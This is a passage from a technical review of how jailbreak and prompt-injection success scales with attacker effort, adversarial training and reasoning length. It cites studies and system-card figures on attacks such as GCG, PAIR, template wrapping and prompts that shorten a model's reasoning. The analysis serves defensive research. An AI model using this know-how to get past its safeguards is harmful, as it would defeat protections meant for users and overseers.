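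The slope also depends on the attack. Feng and colleagues measured success rates against GPT-4.1-mini at 200 and 1,000 attempts, which gives a local slope for each attack. The success rate of ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text appended to a harmful request, rose from 66.9% to 75.2%, a slope of 0.18. The success rate of the attack from the 2024 study rose from 83.3% to 92.6%, a slope of 0.51. A third attack had a slope of 0.77 when scored by one automated judge and 2.3 when scored by another, but the second figure depends on a final failure rate of 0.03%, which is less than one request out of 159.

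So the same model's slope on the same requests can differ almost threefold depending on the attack, and models with similar slopes under one attack may not have similar slopes under another. The ranking of the attacks can also change with the number of attempts. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on the first attempt, but the 2024 attack had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A before-and-after comparison of slopes is meaningful only if the attack, the requests and the judge stay the same.

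### Whether the exponent is fixed

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed exponent to change. The argument uses a trap model, which physicists developed to describe how particles in a glass escape from one arrangement to another. Here a jailbreak is an escape over a barrier:

p = e^(−A − H/T)

A is the request's baseline barrier. H is an extra barrier, drawn at random each time the attacker slightly alters the request. T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Averaged over the alterations, an attempt succeeds with probability e^(−E), where E is a single effective barrier for that request.

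Biroli assumes that E has a roughly normal distribution across requests, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The success chance p is then log-normal. Near zero, a log-normal density falls faster than any power of p, so the condition in Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem fails. The slope keeps rising as the attacker makes more attempts, and for large n it is about (ln n − μ)/σ². Biroli disputes only the assumption that real requests have a power-law tail, not the theorem itself.

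Biroli tested the model on five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main attack added random noise to the numerical encoding of each request, which requires access to the language model's internals. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the local slope rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and did not level off. Biroli fitted the model to a separate run, with 100 altered versions of each request and 300 answers to each version. On two Qwen models, the fits predicted the failure rate for up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

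The automated judge behind those numbers was poor. When a person checked a sample of the answers it had marked as harmful on one model, only 14% were harmful. For a stricter judge, the figure was 79%. With both judges, the slope drifted upwards and Biroli's formula predicted better than the Beta distribution, so the drift seems more reliable than the exact values. It is unknown whether the drift also occurs in larger or commercial models.

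Defences are harder to compare when the local slope changes with the number of attempts. In the trap model, dividing every success chance by ten raises μ by 2.3 and leaves σ unchanged. The curve moves to the right without changing shape, and the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to reach any given failure rate. But the local slope at a fixed number of attempts falls, because the attacker is at an earlier, flatter part of the curve. With the values Biroli fitted for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the local slope at 1,000 attempts would drop from about 0.96 to about 0.50. A researcher who compared slopes over the same range of attempts could easily report, mistakenly, that this defence had halved the exponent. The circuit-breaking result might be an example of this mistake, which can be avoided by comparing the two curves at the same failure rate.

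To flatten the curve in this model, a defence has to increase σ, the spread of the barriers. Ordinary instruction tuning appears to have done so for Qwen2.5-7B. The base version had a mean barrier of 0.72 and a spread of 0.32, while the instruction-tuned version had a mean of 4.40 and a spread of 1.76. Training therefore seems to have changed both the constant and the slope, although Biroli set the amount of noise separately for each version, so the comparison is imperfect. However, a wide spread also leaves more requests with low barriers, and attacks on those succeed within the first few attempts.

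Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a different departure from the power law. They compared plain requests with requests to which the attacker had added text optimised to weaken the refusal. Without the added text, the failure rate fell slowly, as a power law. With it, the failure rate of weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell much faster, in the form

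y ≈ C·n^(−ν)·e^(−rn)

where ν is the slope of the power-law part and r is close to the success chance on the hardest request. If even that request has a 1% chance, the exponential factor is 0.90 after ten attempts, 0.37 after 100 and 0.00005 after 1,000. The curve looks like a power law until n is around 1/r and then collapses. For a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed close to a power law under attack.

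Halder and colleagues also built a simplified theory in which a model's possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe. A weak attack makes the unsafe clusters slightly more likely, but some requests remain almost perfectly safe. Under a strong attack, no requests remain that safe, so r is no longer zero.

Biroli thinks the exponential stage may come from the finite size of the test set. Once the attacker has succeeded on every request except the hardest, the failure rate is the chance of still failing on that one divided by the number of requests in the set, and it falls exponentially with further attempts. In Biroli's data, the break from the expected curve came later when the test set was larger, as it should if this explanation is right.

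That result came from random noise, however, whereas Halder and colleagues saw the change when the attacker added optimised text. The finite-list explanation could still cover their case. If the hardest request on a list has a success chance of one in 100,000 per attempt, the exponential stage starts after far more attempts than most tests make. An attack that raises this chance to one in 100 makes the stage start early enough to observe. Repeating the optimised attack with progressively longer lists would settle the question by showing whether the point of change keeps moving. For a developer with a fixed list of dangerous requests, both explanations have the same consequence, because the protection collapses soon after the number of attempts exceeds 1/p, where p is the success chance for the hardest request.

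### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Few developers publish the numbers needed to draw these curves for their own models. When VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026, only Anthropic's gave attack success rates for several different numbers of attempts. Those figures are for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while doing a task. They measure how well the model resists hijacking rather than how often it refuses harmful requests, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same.

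Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, has the fullest curve of attack success against number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance against every target, the success rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The lower actual rate of 63% means that a large group of targets had success chances far below the average. The pattern is the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in tests where it operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that, without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. A uniform 17.8% chance per attempt would have made success within 200 attempts almost certain.

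Anthropic has since retired the Gray Swan benchmark because its models were scoring close to the maximum. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Results from the two benchmarks are not comparable, so the fall in attack success rate from 33.6% at ten attempts for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% at 15 attempts for Opus 5 does not measure progress. Within each benchmark, the published figures are enough to calculate the local slope of the log-odds, the measure that Howe and colleagues used for success rates.

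| Benchmark and model | Fewer attempts | More attempts | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% at 1 | 33.6% at 10 | 1.01 |
| Older, Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.6% at 10 | 63% at 100 | 0.53 |
| Newer, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% at 1 | 5.5% at 15 | 0.90 |
| Newer, Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% at 1 | 2.0% at 15 | 0.86 |
| Newer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% at 1 | 20.0% at 15 | 0.76 |

The slope hardly changed between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Because the 0.2% figure is rounded, the slope for Opus 5 could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.96. Achieving the same result takes about three times as many attempts against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8 (15 rather than roughly five).

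The test shows what looks like a change in the constant alone, and it could hardly have shown anything else. When success is rare, the success rate after n attempts is close to n times the average chance of success per attempt, however that chance varies across targets. The log-odds slope therefore starts near one for every model. The exponent b depends on the hardest targets, which have almost no effect on the result until attempts have succeeded on most of the others.

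Tests with 200 attempts per scenario come closer to this range. In 40 coding scenarios, an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models succeeded in 7.0% of its attempts against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, and at least once in 23 scenarios. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, and at least once in 13 scenarios. The success rate per attempt fell by a factor of more than twelve, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell by less than half. The log-odds slope between one attempt and 200 was 0.54 for Opus 4.8 and 0.84 for Opus 5. Without extended thinking, it fell from 0.85 to 0.78. These figures don't establish a trend, because there were only 40 scenarios and the slope changed in opposite directions with and without extended thinking.

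The computer-use results show more about how successes are distributed across scenarios. Opus 5 with extended thinking faced 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of them succeeded. All of those roughly 15 successes came in a single scenario, where the attacker's success rate was about 7.5%. If the success rate had been 0.54% in every scenario, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them. The other 13 scenarios may be impossible for the attacker, which would mean a floor, or just very hard, which would mean a shallow slope. An attacker who fails 200 times in a row could still have a success chance of up to about 1.5% per attempt, and at that rate would almost certainly succeed within 2,000 attempts.

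## Adversarial training as attack and defence compute grow

The experiments on repeated attempts varied only the attacker's effort. A developer can respond by increasing its own effort, most directly through adversarial training. The value of that effort depends on how much extra work each added unit of defence creates for the attacker. Howe and colleagues measured this by varying the attacker's compute, the developer's compute and the size of the model.

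### The training loop

They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, stopping at 7 billion for adversarial training. To turn each model into a classifier, they replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples of a task.

The study used six tasks: spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and saying which of two words is longer. Qwen2.5 did only the first four. Even the smallest models can do most of these tasks, so the researchers could compare robustness across three orders of magnitude in model size. Small models fail open-ended requests too often, even without an attack, for the comparison to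 be fair.

The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the input. At each iteration it uses the model's gradients to find promising changes to single tokens, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. The attacker therefore needs access to the model's weights.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on word length size made no difference. Larger models often had a shallower slope of log-odds of attack success against attack compute, so a persistent attacker gained less from adding compute. But with BEAST, an attack that builds its string one token at a time, the slope on spam got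 steeper as Pythia models grew.

Adversarial training then repeated these steps:

1. Attack 200 examples from the training set, using the current version of the model, and add the results to a growing pool with their correct labels.
2. Put together a training set of 1,000 examples. Up to 800 come from the pool and the rest are ordinary. Once the pool holds more than 800, favour recent examples and those the model handles worst.
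3. Train the model on this set, save a copy, and start again with a stronger attack. The attack grows from 8 iterations at the beginning of training to 64 at the end.

To keep the total compute similar across sizes, the researchers ran 60 rounds for the smallest Pythia models and only five for the largest.

Defence compute includes the search for attacks and the training, and most of it probably goes to the search. Attacking 200 examples for 8 iterations, with 128 candidates per iteration, requires running the model more than 200,000 times, while the training step covers only 1,000 examples.

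Adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

At an earlier stage of the project, small models seemed to level off at higher attack success rates than large ones after 30 rounds of adversarial training. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), a post on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, reported this result but warned that small models might need many more rounds. In later experiments with longer training and a different schedule of attacks, the apparent floors disappeared, or at least moved below 5%.

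### The return on extra defence compute

In the plot by Howe and colleagues of attack compute against defence compute, each model size has its own line. If a line is straight on logarithmic axes, then

A = c·D^s

where A is the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate, D is the defence compute spent so far, s is the slope and c is the constant. A developer wants s to be large. At s = 1, the attacker has to double A whenever the developer doubles D. The measured slopes were below 1 at every size, so if both sides double their compute, the attack succeeds more often.

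The paper does not give fitted values for s. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who used 100 times as much compute on defence would make the attack require only 10 times as much compute. To keep up with an attacker whose compute had grown 100-fold, the developer would have to use 10,000 times as much.

A slope below 1 describes how attack and defence compute grow, and it does not mean that the attack takes less compute in total. The developer spends D once, while an attacker spends A on each input. Someone who wants to get a thousand spam emails past a filter has to spend A a thousand times, unless one string works on many emails. GCG as used here optimises a new string for each input.

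Howe and colleagues also point out that GCG is an inefficient way to find training examples, and that methods which perturb a model's internal activations need less compute. They suggest that such a method could change the slope in the defender's favour, but it might equally change only the constant. If a new search method always needed a tenth of the compute, the same training budget would allow ten times as much training. With s = 0.5, the attack would then need 3.2 times as much compute at every training budget, without making the line steeper. The slope would improve only if the saving grew with the budget.

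It is also unclear how adversarial training changes the curve of attack success against attack compute. On spam, one attack used about a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on each example. Adversarial training using 0.001% of the pretraining compute cut the attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. The odds of success therefore fell at least ninefold, but we can't tell from one level of attack compute whether the curve's slope changed or the curve only shifted.

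### Larger models on the same plot

Howe and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from comparing models of different sizes. Large models keep their head start throughout adversarial training, and their lines on the plot sit further up and to the left. They argue that if this continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

A higher line is not enough to show this, because part of the rise is simply the cost of running a bigger model. Take a model k times as large, and suppose it needs the same number of training rounds and withstands the same number of attack iterations. Every round and every iteration costs k times as much, so both D and A are multiplied by k. Substituting these into the equation gives the larger model's line:

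A = k^(1−s)·c·D^s

With s = 0.5 and k = 100, this line is ten times as high as the old one, although the larger model is no harder to fool per iteration. Each point has moved along a line of slope 1, so attack and defence compute have grown by the same factor. The defender gains an advantage only if the larger model also needs fewer rounds of training or withstands more attack iterations.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training and less training data than small models to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute because each round required more. Whether this favours the defender depends on how quickly the total compute grows with model size.

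Canale (2026) estimated this growth in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, using data that Howe and colleagues had released. The estimate was one test of a wider framework for how the effort of making models safe grows with their size. Canale published the analysis plan before looking at any results. The data covered eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The main task, spam, had two training runs at each model size.

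For each run, Canale found the defence compute needed to cut the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack to 10% or less. The rate had to stay there at the next checkpoint the researchers tested, and accuracy on ordinary inputs had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value. All 16 runs met the target, and the compute they needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for this burden exponent is 0.42 to 0.78.

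The largest of the eight models is about 340 times the size of the smallest, so by this fit it needed about 33 times as much defence compute. As a share of pretraining compute, defence compute fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42, so the largest model needed roughly a twelfth as many as the smallest.

The other three tasks that Canale analysed gave lower exponents.

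| Task | Burden exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

The result for spam was also fairly stable when the target changed from 10%. The exponent was 0.58 with a 5% target and 0.47 with a 20% target. With a weaker test attack of 32 or 64 iterations, it was 0.50.

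### Why both slopes can be below one

A slope below 1 is bad for the developer on the plot of attack compute against defence compute, but good on Canale's plot of defence compute against model size, where it means that defence compute grows more slowly than the model. The first plot applies to a developer who keeps the same model and trains it against more attacks, while the second applies to one who moves to a larger model and trains it until it meets the same target.

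It helps to put the second decision on the same axes as the first. Canale's target specifies an attack of 128 iterations for every model. Each iteration costs roughly in proportion to N, so the attack compute in the target grows as N while the defence compute grows as N^0.60. From one size to the next, attack compute therefore grows as defence compute to the power 1/0.60, or about 1.7. (The ends of the 95% interval give 1.3 and 2.4.)

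| Change | Defence compute | Attack compute |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, more adversarial training (illustrative slope of 0.5) | × 100 | × 10 |
| Same model, much more adversarial training | × 10,000 | × 100 |
| Model 100 times as large, trained to the same target | × 16 | × 100 |

This fits what Howe and colleagues expected from the positions of their lines. Each line rises slowly, but a developer who changes models moves to a higher line, and the points reached this way can rise with a slope above 1.

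The third row, however, looks better than it should because the comparison leaves out pretraining. All the Pythia models read the same 300 billion tokens, so a model 100 times as large takes 100 times as much compute to pretrain, and the developer's total compute then grows about as fast as the attacker's. Developers usually increase the training data along with the model, and if both grow a hundredfold, pretraining takes 10,000 times as much compute and the slope falls back to 0.5. Building a larger model would therefore be an inefficient way to gain robustness alone, but a developer who wants the larger model anyway gets the favourable slope without extra pretraining. Howe and colleagues add that a more capable model is also a more attractive target.

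The exponent of 0.60 may be too low because the training recipe changed with size. The training attack strengthens from 8 to 64 iterations over each run, whatever its length. After five rounds, a model scheduled for five rounds has reached 64 iterations, while one scheduled for 60 is still at about 13. Small models may therefore spend many rounds on attacks too weak to teach them much, which would exaggerate how much training they need and make the growth with size look slower than it is.

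For the true exponent to be 1, this effect would have to overstate the smallest model's compute about tenfold relative to the largest model's. That seems like a lot, since rounds with weak attacks also use less compute. Canale checked the four smallest models, which all had the same 60-round schedule, and got an exponent of 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, so the check was inconclusive.

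The exponent may also rise with model size. A curve that bends upwards fitted the spam data slightly better than a straight line, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.06). The analysis stops at 2.6 billion parameters, so the exponent for models hundreds of times larger is unknown.

### Attacks that the training did not cover

All of these slopes are for cases where the attacker uses the kind of attack the developer trained against. Howe and colleagues tested other kinds of attack, and the results ranged from good to very poor.

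Models trained against GCG with up to 64 iterations also resisted GCG with 128 iterations, as well as BEAST, a weaker attack. Protection against BEAST was roughly proportional to protection against GCG, regardless of model size.

When the attacker put the GCG string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. Against the original attack, larger models mainly started out more robust, but against the moved string, size also affected how quickly robustness grew with further training.

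The protection from adversarial training did not reliably transfer, at any model size, to an attack that placed a string at the start of the text, though the researchers ran this test with only one random seed because it was expensive. The slope of attack compute against defence compute, already below 1, was even lower when the attack was new. An attacker who can move the string to the front may therefore avoid most of the extra compute that the defence was meant to require.

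Training against a weak attack gave limited protection against a strong one. The researchers trained some models on RandomToken, which tries strings of random tokens until one works, and then tested them with GCG. GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, while large models benefited less. The 2024 post had instead reported that protection transferred only in the larger models. It covered sizes up to about a billion parameters and tested with only ten iterations of GCG, so the disagreement may come from the strength of the attack used in testing.

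Canale found that RandomToken training never met the 10% target at any model size within the measured range. GCG's lowest success rates on the four tasks were between 15% and 35%, though more training might have reduced them further. Calculating an exponent requires knowing the amount of training needed to reach the target, so none could be calculated here. An exponent such as 0.60 is therefore specific to the pairing of training attack and test attack.

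### The cost of attacking chat models

Classifiers have a clear definition of failure, but most concern about jailbreaks involves models that write text. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute it takes to get harmful answers from such models. It tested attacks of at most ten steps on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, and recorded the average compute spent by the point where the attack had succeeded on half of the requests.

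They compared three attacks. GCG is the gradient attack described above. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal. JailBroken wraps the request in a randomly chosen template, such as a role-play scenario or an encoding that disguises the words. The table gives the compute each attack needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of operations.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
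|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3, base model | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 | 45 | 25 |

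The largest Qwen2.5 model tested was roughly 15 times the size of the smallest, and attacking it took 20 times as much compute with GCG but only 2.8 times as much with JailBroken. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against compute-heavy gradient attacks like GCG, but poorly against templates like JailBroken that need little compute.

The gap between 20 and 2.8 exaggerates this. Each GCG step runs the target model more than a hundred times, so attacking a much larger model takes much more compute even if it is no harder to jailbreak. By the paper's formula, one reply from the 0.5B model takes no more than about 0.3 trillion operations, so most of the 8 trillion for JailBroken must come from the separate language model that judges whether each answer is harmful. The judge uses about the same compute whatever the size of the target, which hides much of the growth in the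 compute used to run the target.

Success rates after ten steps do not depend on how the researchers counted compute, and they support a weaker version of the conclusion. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, while JailBroken's fell only from 99% to 94%.

An attacker may also be able to save compute by developing the attack on a smaller model. The researchers optimised GCG strings on Qwen2.5-0.5B and used them against Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly to about 15% and then levelled off, so this works for only some requests. For those requests, though, the compute needed for the search depends on the small model's size, which weakens the argument that attacks must take more compute as models grow.

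In the Tulu 3 results, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, made an 8-billion-parameter model much harder to attack. Two later stages removed some of that protection. The first, preference training, used pairs of better and worse answers, and the second rewarded the model for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. The JailBroken attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the supervised stage, 67% after the preference stage and 90% at the end. Attacking the finished model with JailBroken still took almost three times as much compute as attacking the base model, down from nearly six times after the supervised stage.

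A cost multiplier measured halfway through training may not still hold when the model is released. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewards for correct answers may displace careful refusals.

The last pair of models in the table comes closest to an experiment on adversarial training. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL was trained with reinforcement learning on attacks written in ordinary language. The success rate after ten steps fell from 98% to 75% for PAIR, which also writes in ordinary language, but rose from 36% to 67% for GCG, whose strings are mostly gibberish. This is worse than the result for the classifiers, where training on one attack at worst failed to help against another.

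Under PAIR, the two models' curves also crossed. The original model was safer against attacks that used little compute, but SafeRL was safer against those that used more. Curves that differ only by a constant cannot cross, so the training must have changed more than the constant. A tester who used little compute would have concluded that the training made the model less safe. Because of the ten-step limit, it is unclear how far SafeRL's advantage extends, and the researchers did not test attacks designed around each model's defences.

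### The longer record on images

Researchers have used adversarial training on image classifiers for much longer. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The attacker may change each pixel's value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, and the score is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly. The usual attack, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four methods. Studies that use this test therefore measure how robustness grows with the developer's compute, but not how it changes when the attacker also uses more compute.

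Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models over a hundredfold range of compute. They took the best score at each level of compute and fitted

accuracy = 50.86·(compute)^0.01

where accuracy is a percentage. The exponent is so small that 100 times as much compute raises accuracy by only about 5% of its value, for example from 57% to 60%. Their best model scored 60.14%. Extending the formula to 71%, which was then the record, gives roughly 16 million times as much compute. Even that figure is very uncertain, because the published exponent has only one significant digit. A true value of 0.015 would make it about 60,000 times.

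Other researchers had reached 71% without anything like that increase, by using better training recipes and up to 50 million synthetic images, where Debenedetti and colleagues used one million. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that accuracy grew much faster with compute when training included synthetic images. They failed to reproduce a published score of 63.58%, getting 59.92% with what should have been the same recipe, so some of the shallow slope may be due to their set-up.

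Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of model size, quantity of data and quality of data. Their measure, L, is a loss that combines errors on attacked and ordinary images, so lower is better. For synthetic images as good as real ones, they found

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/M^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and M is the number of training images. The last term is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. A thousandfold increase in compute, split evenly between a larger model and more images, would cut the other two terms by a little over half.

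Translated into accuracy, the floor corresponds to about 90%. With the synthetic images actually available, it was worse. One of the best image generators gave a floor of 0.56, which corresponds to roughly 84% accuracy. Better images thus raised the limit itself. (They could not have changed the exponents in this fit, because the formula holds those fixed.)

Bartoldson and colleagues used their equations to choose more efficient combinations of model size and data, and reached a record 73.71%. They also estimated that, even with unlimited good data, matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

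Humans also scored about 90%. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model. Their average score was 90.46%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. In 727 of the images, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer clearly fitted; a frog, for example, might have become unrecognisable or looked like another animal. Without those images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Much of the error floor therefore comes from the test, which counts some reasonable answers as mistakes.

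Progress on this kind of test seems to have been slow since then. On CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 categories, a 2023 model still leads the RobustBench leaderboard, with 42.67% accuracy under the standard attack. A 2024 entry built on the same model scored 44.78%, but an attack better suited to it lowered that to 42.25%.

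## Longer reasoning as a defence

Adversarial training uses computation before a developer releases a model. The developer can also use more computation while the model is answering, by letting it write more intermediate reasoning before it replies. The extra text gives the model more chances to detect that an instruction came from a web page instead of its user, or that a draft answer breaks a rule in its prompt.

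The horizontal axis is now reasoning length, measured in tokens or compute. The vertical axis is usually attack success at a fixed attack effort. A study that also varies attack effort can show how much effort an attack needs at each reasoning length.

### Tasks with clear rules

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied reasoning compute and the attacker's resources for two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. For defence, they changed only how much reasoning they requested and did not train the models against the attacks. Most of their plots are heat maps with reasoning compute on the horizontal axis, the attacker's resources on the vertical axis, and colour showing how often the attack succeeded.

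The simplest tasks were arithmetic. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags, and the attacker controlled the text between them. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In a many-shot attack, longer prompts helped the attacker, but at any fixed prompt length the success rate tended to zero as the model reasoned for longer. The success rate also fell to zero in most settings when the researchers planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read.

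More reasoning occasionally helped the attacker at first. A model has to solve the problem before it can multiply the answer by seven, so with very little reasoning it failed at the attacker's task too.

Reasoning also helped somewhat against an attacker who had access to the model's internals and could replace words with optimised vectors. With enough of these vectors, though, the attack still worked well at the longest reasoning lengths tested.

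Zaremba and colleagues fitted no exponents, so the heat maps do not give a slope. Their test with human attackers comes closest to giving one. Forty people, who did not know which of five reasoning levels they faced, looked for prompts that broke OpenAI's content rules until they had 20 working prompts per level. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest.

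Attacks therefore took about twice as much effort at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. With 20 successes per level, each average could easily be off by a fifth, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. The published table numbers the levels from 1 to 5 but does not give the amount of reasoning used at each. If the highest level used four times as much reasoning as the lowest, attack effort grew as reasoning to the power 0.5. If it used 16 times as much, the power was 0.26.

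### Ambiguous rules

More reasoning did not help when an automated attacker could rewrite harmful requests freely. The attacker had up to 25 tries, learned from each failure, and usually succeeded within a few tries at every reasoning level.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the failures to unclear rules. Many of the requests sought information with both harmless and harmful uses, and the attacker often began by removing any sign of bad intent. One request asked how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught. The model refused it, but gave a general overview when the researchers asked how people had done this in the past. The automated grader counted that as a failure, although the researchers saw nothing illegal in the answer. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it can't determine what an unclear rule should forbid.

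This explanation is plausible, and another of their tests supports it. They combined 60 requests that clearly violated OpenAI's policies with 35 known jailbreaks, and robustness rose almost steadily with more reasoning. However, those jailbreaks were fixed, while the automated attacker adapted to each refusal, so the clarity of the rules may not account for the whole difference. Real content policies will always have some unclear cases, and these set a minimum attack success rate that more reasoning does not lower.

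Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less, which made other attacks on it more effective. They also found that, at every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the typical case, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

### Adversarial training and reasoning together

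Longer reasoning did much less against doctored images. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures altered to fool AI models, the attack success rate against a version of o1 that accepts images fell from 46% to 39% at the most reasoning tested. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis. It predicts that extra computation at answering time helps more when the model's training data resembles the components of the attacked input.

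The idea is that a model can only apply a rule to something it has perceived correctly. In one example, the researchers asked three models to describe an altered picture of an American coot, a black water bird, and passed each description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify. A model with no adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. The most heavily trained model described a black bird. Given that description, Claude named the wrong bird when it reasoned briefly and the right one when it reasoned for longer.

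The main experiment used the same three models. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training, FARE-LLaVA had light adversarial training on its image encoder, and Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training throughout. The attacker had full access to each model and adjusted the image's pixels step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as "cube" for a football. As a defence, the researchers added a correct description of the object to the prompt and told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the image. They repeated the description K times to use more compute.

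The table gives the number of steps the attacker needed, averaged over four images and three kinds of question, when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range.

| Adversarial training | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 | Cost multiplier, K = 0 to 5 | Local slope, K = 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| High | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 | 2.5 | 0.14 |

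McDonald and colleagues point to the steeper line for the more robust models. They drew it on linear axes, where a model that starts higher looks steeper even if every model gains the same percentage. But the multipliers also rise with adversarial training, so the choice of axes alone doesn't explain the steeper line.

The evidence for a change in slope is weaker. Most of the gain for the highly trained model came from including the description once. The further rise from 50.8 steps to 63.2 is small beside standard errors of eight to ten steps. Length alone may also have contributed, since random text in place of the description raised that model's figure from 15.5 steps to 27.5 in a check on a single image.

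Still, the interaction matters for how researchers test defences. Someone who tried the description only on the untrained model would measure a multiplier of 1.2 and might discard the description. Someone who tried adversarial training without the description would measure 25.4/6.2, or 4.1. If the two defences worked independently, their combined multiplier would be 4.9 and the attacker would need about 30 steps. The attacker needed 63. Separate tests underestimated both defences because each was about twice as effective when combined with the other. The same could be true of the classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained, which wrote no reasoning, so their slopes may not carry over to models that do.

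McDonald and colleagues also asked the models to describe each Attack-Bard image before classifying it, because repeating a sentence in the prompt is not reasoning. Accuracy on the altered images rose from 38.0% to 44.5% with no adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with the medium amount, and from 62.0% to 73.0% with the high amount. Only the last two gains were statistically significant at the researchers' 1% level.

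But the gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 images, which are not very different. The three models' odds improved by factors of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model with no special robustness training, went from 13% to 18%, which also improved its odds by a factor of 1.5. These results fit the hypothesis but don't give it much support.

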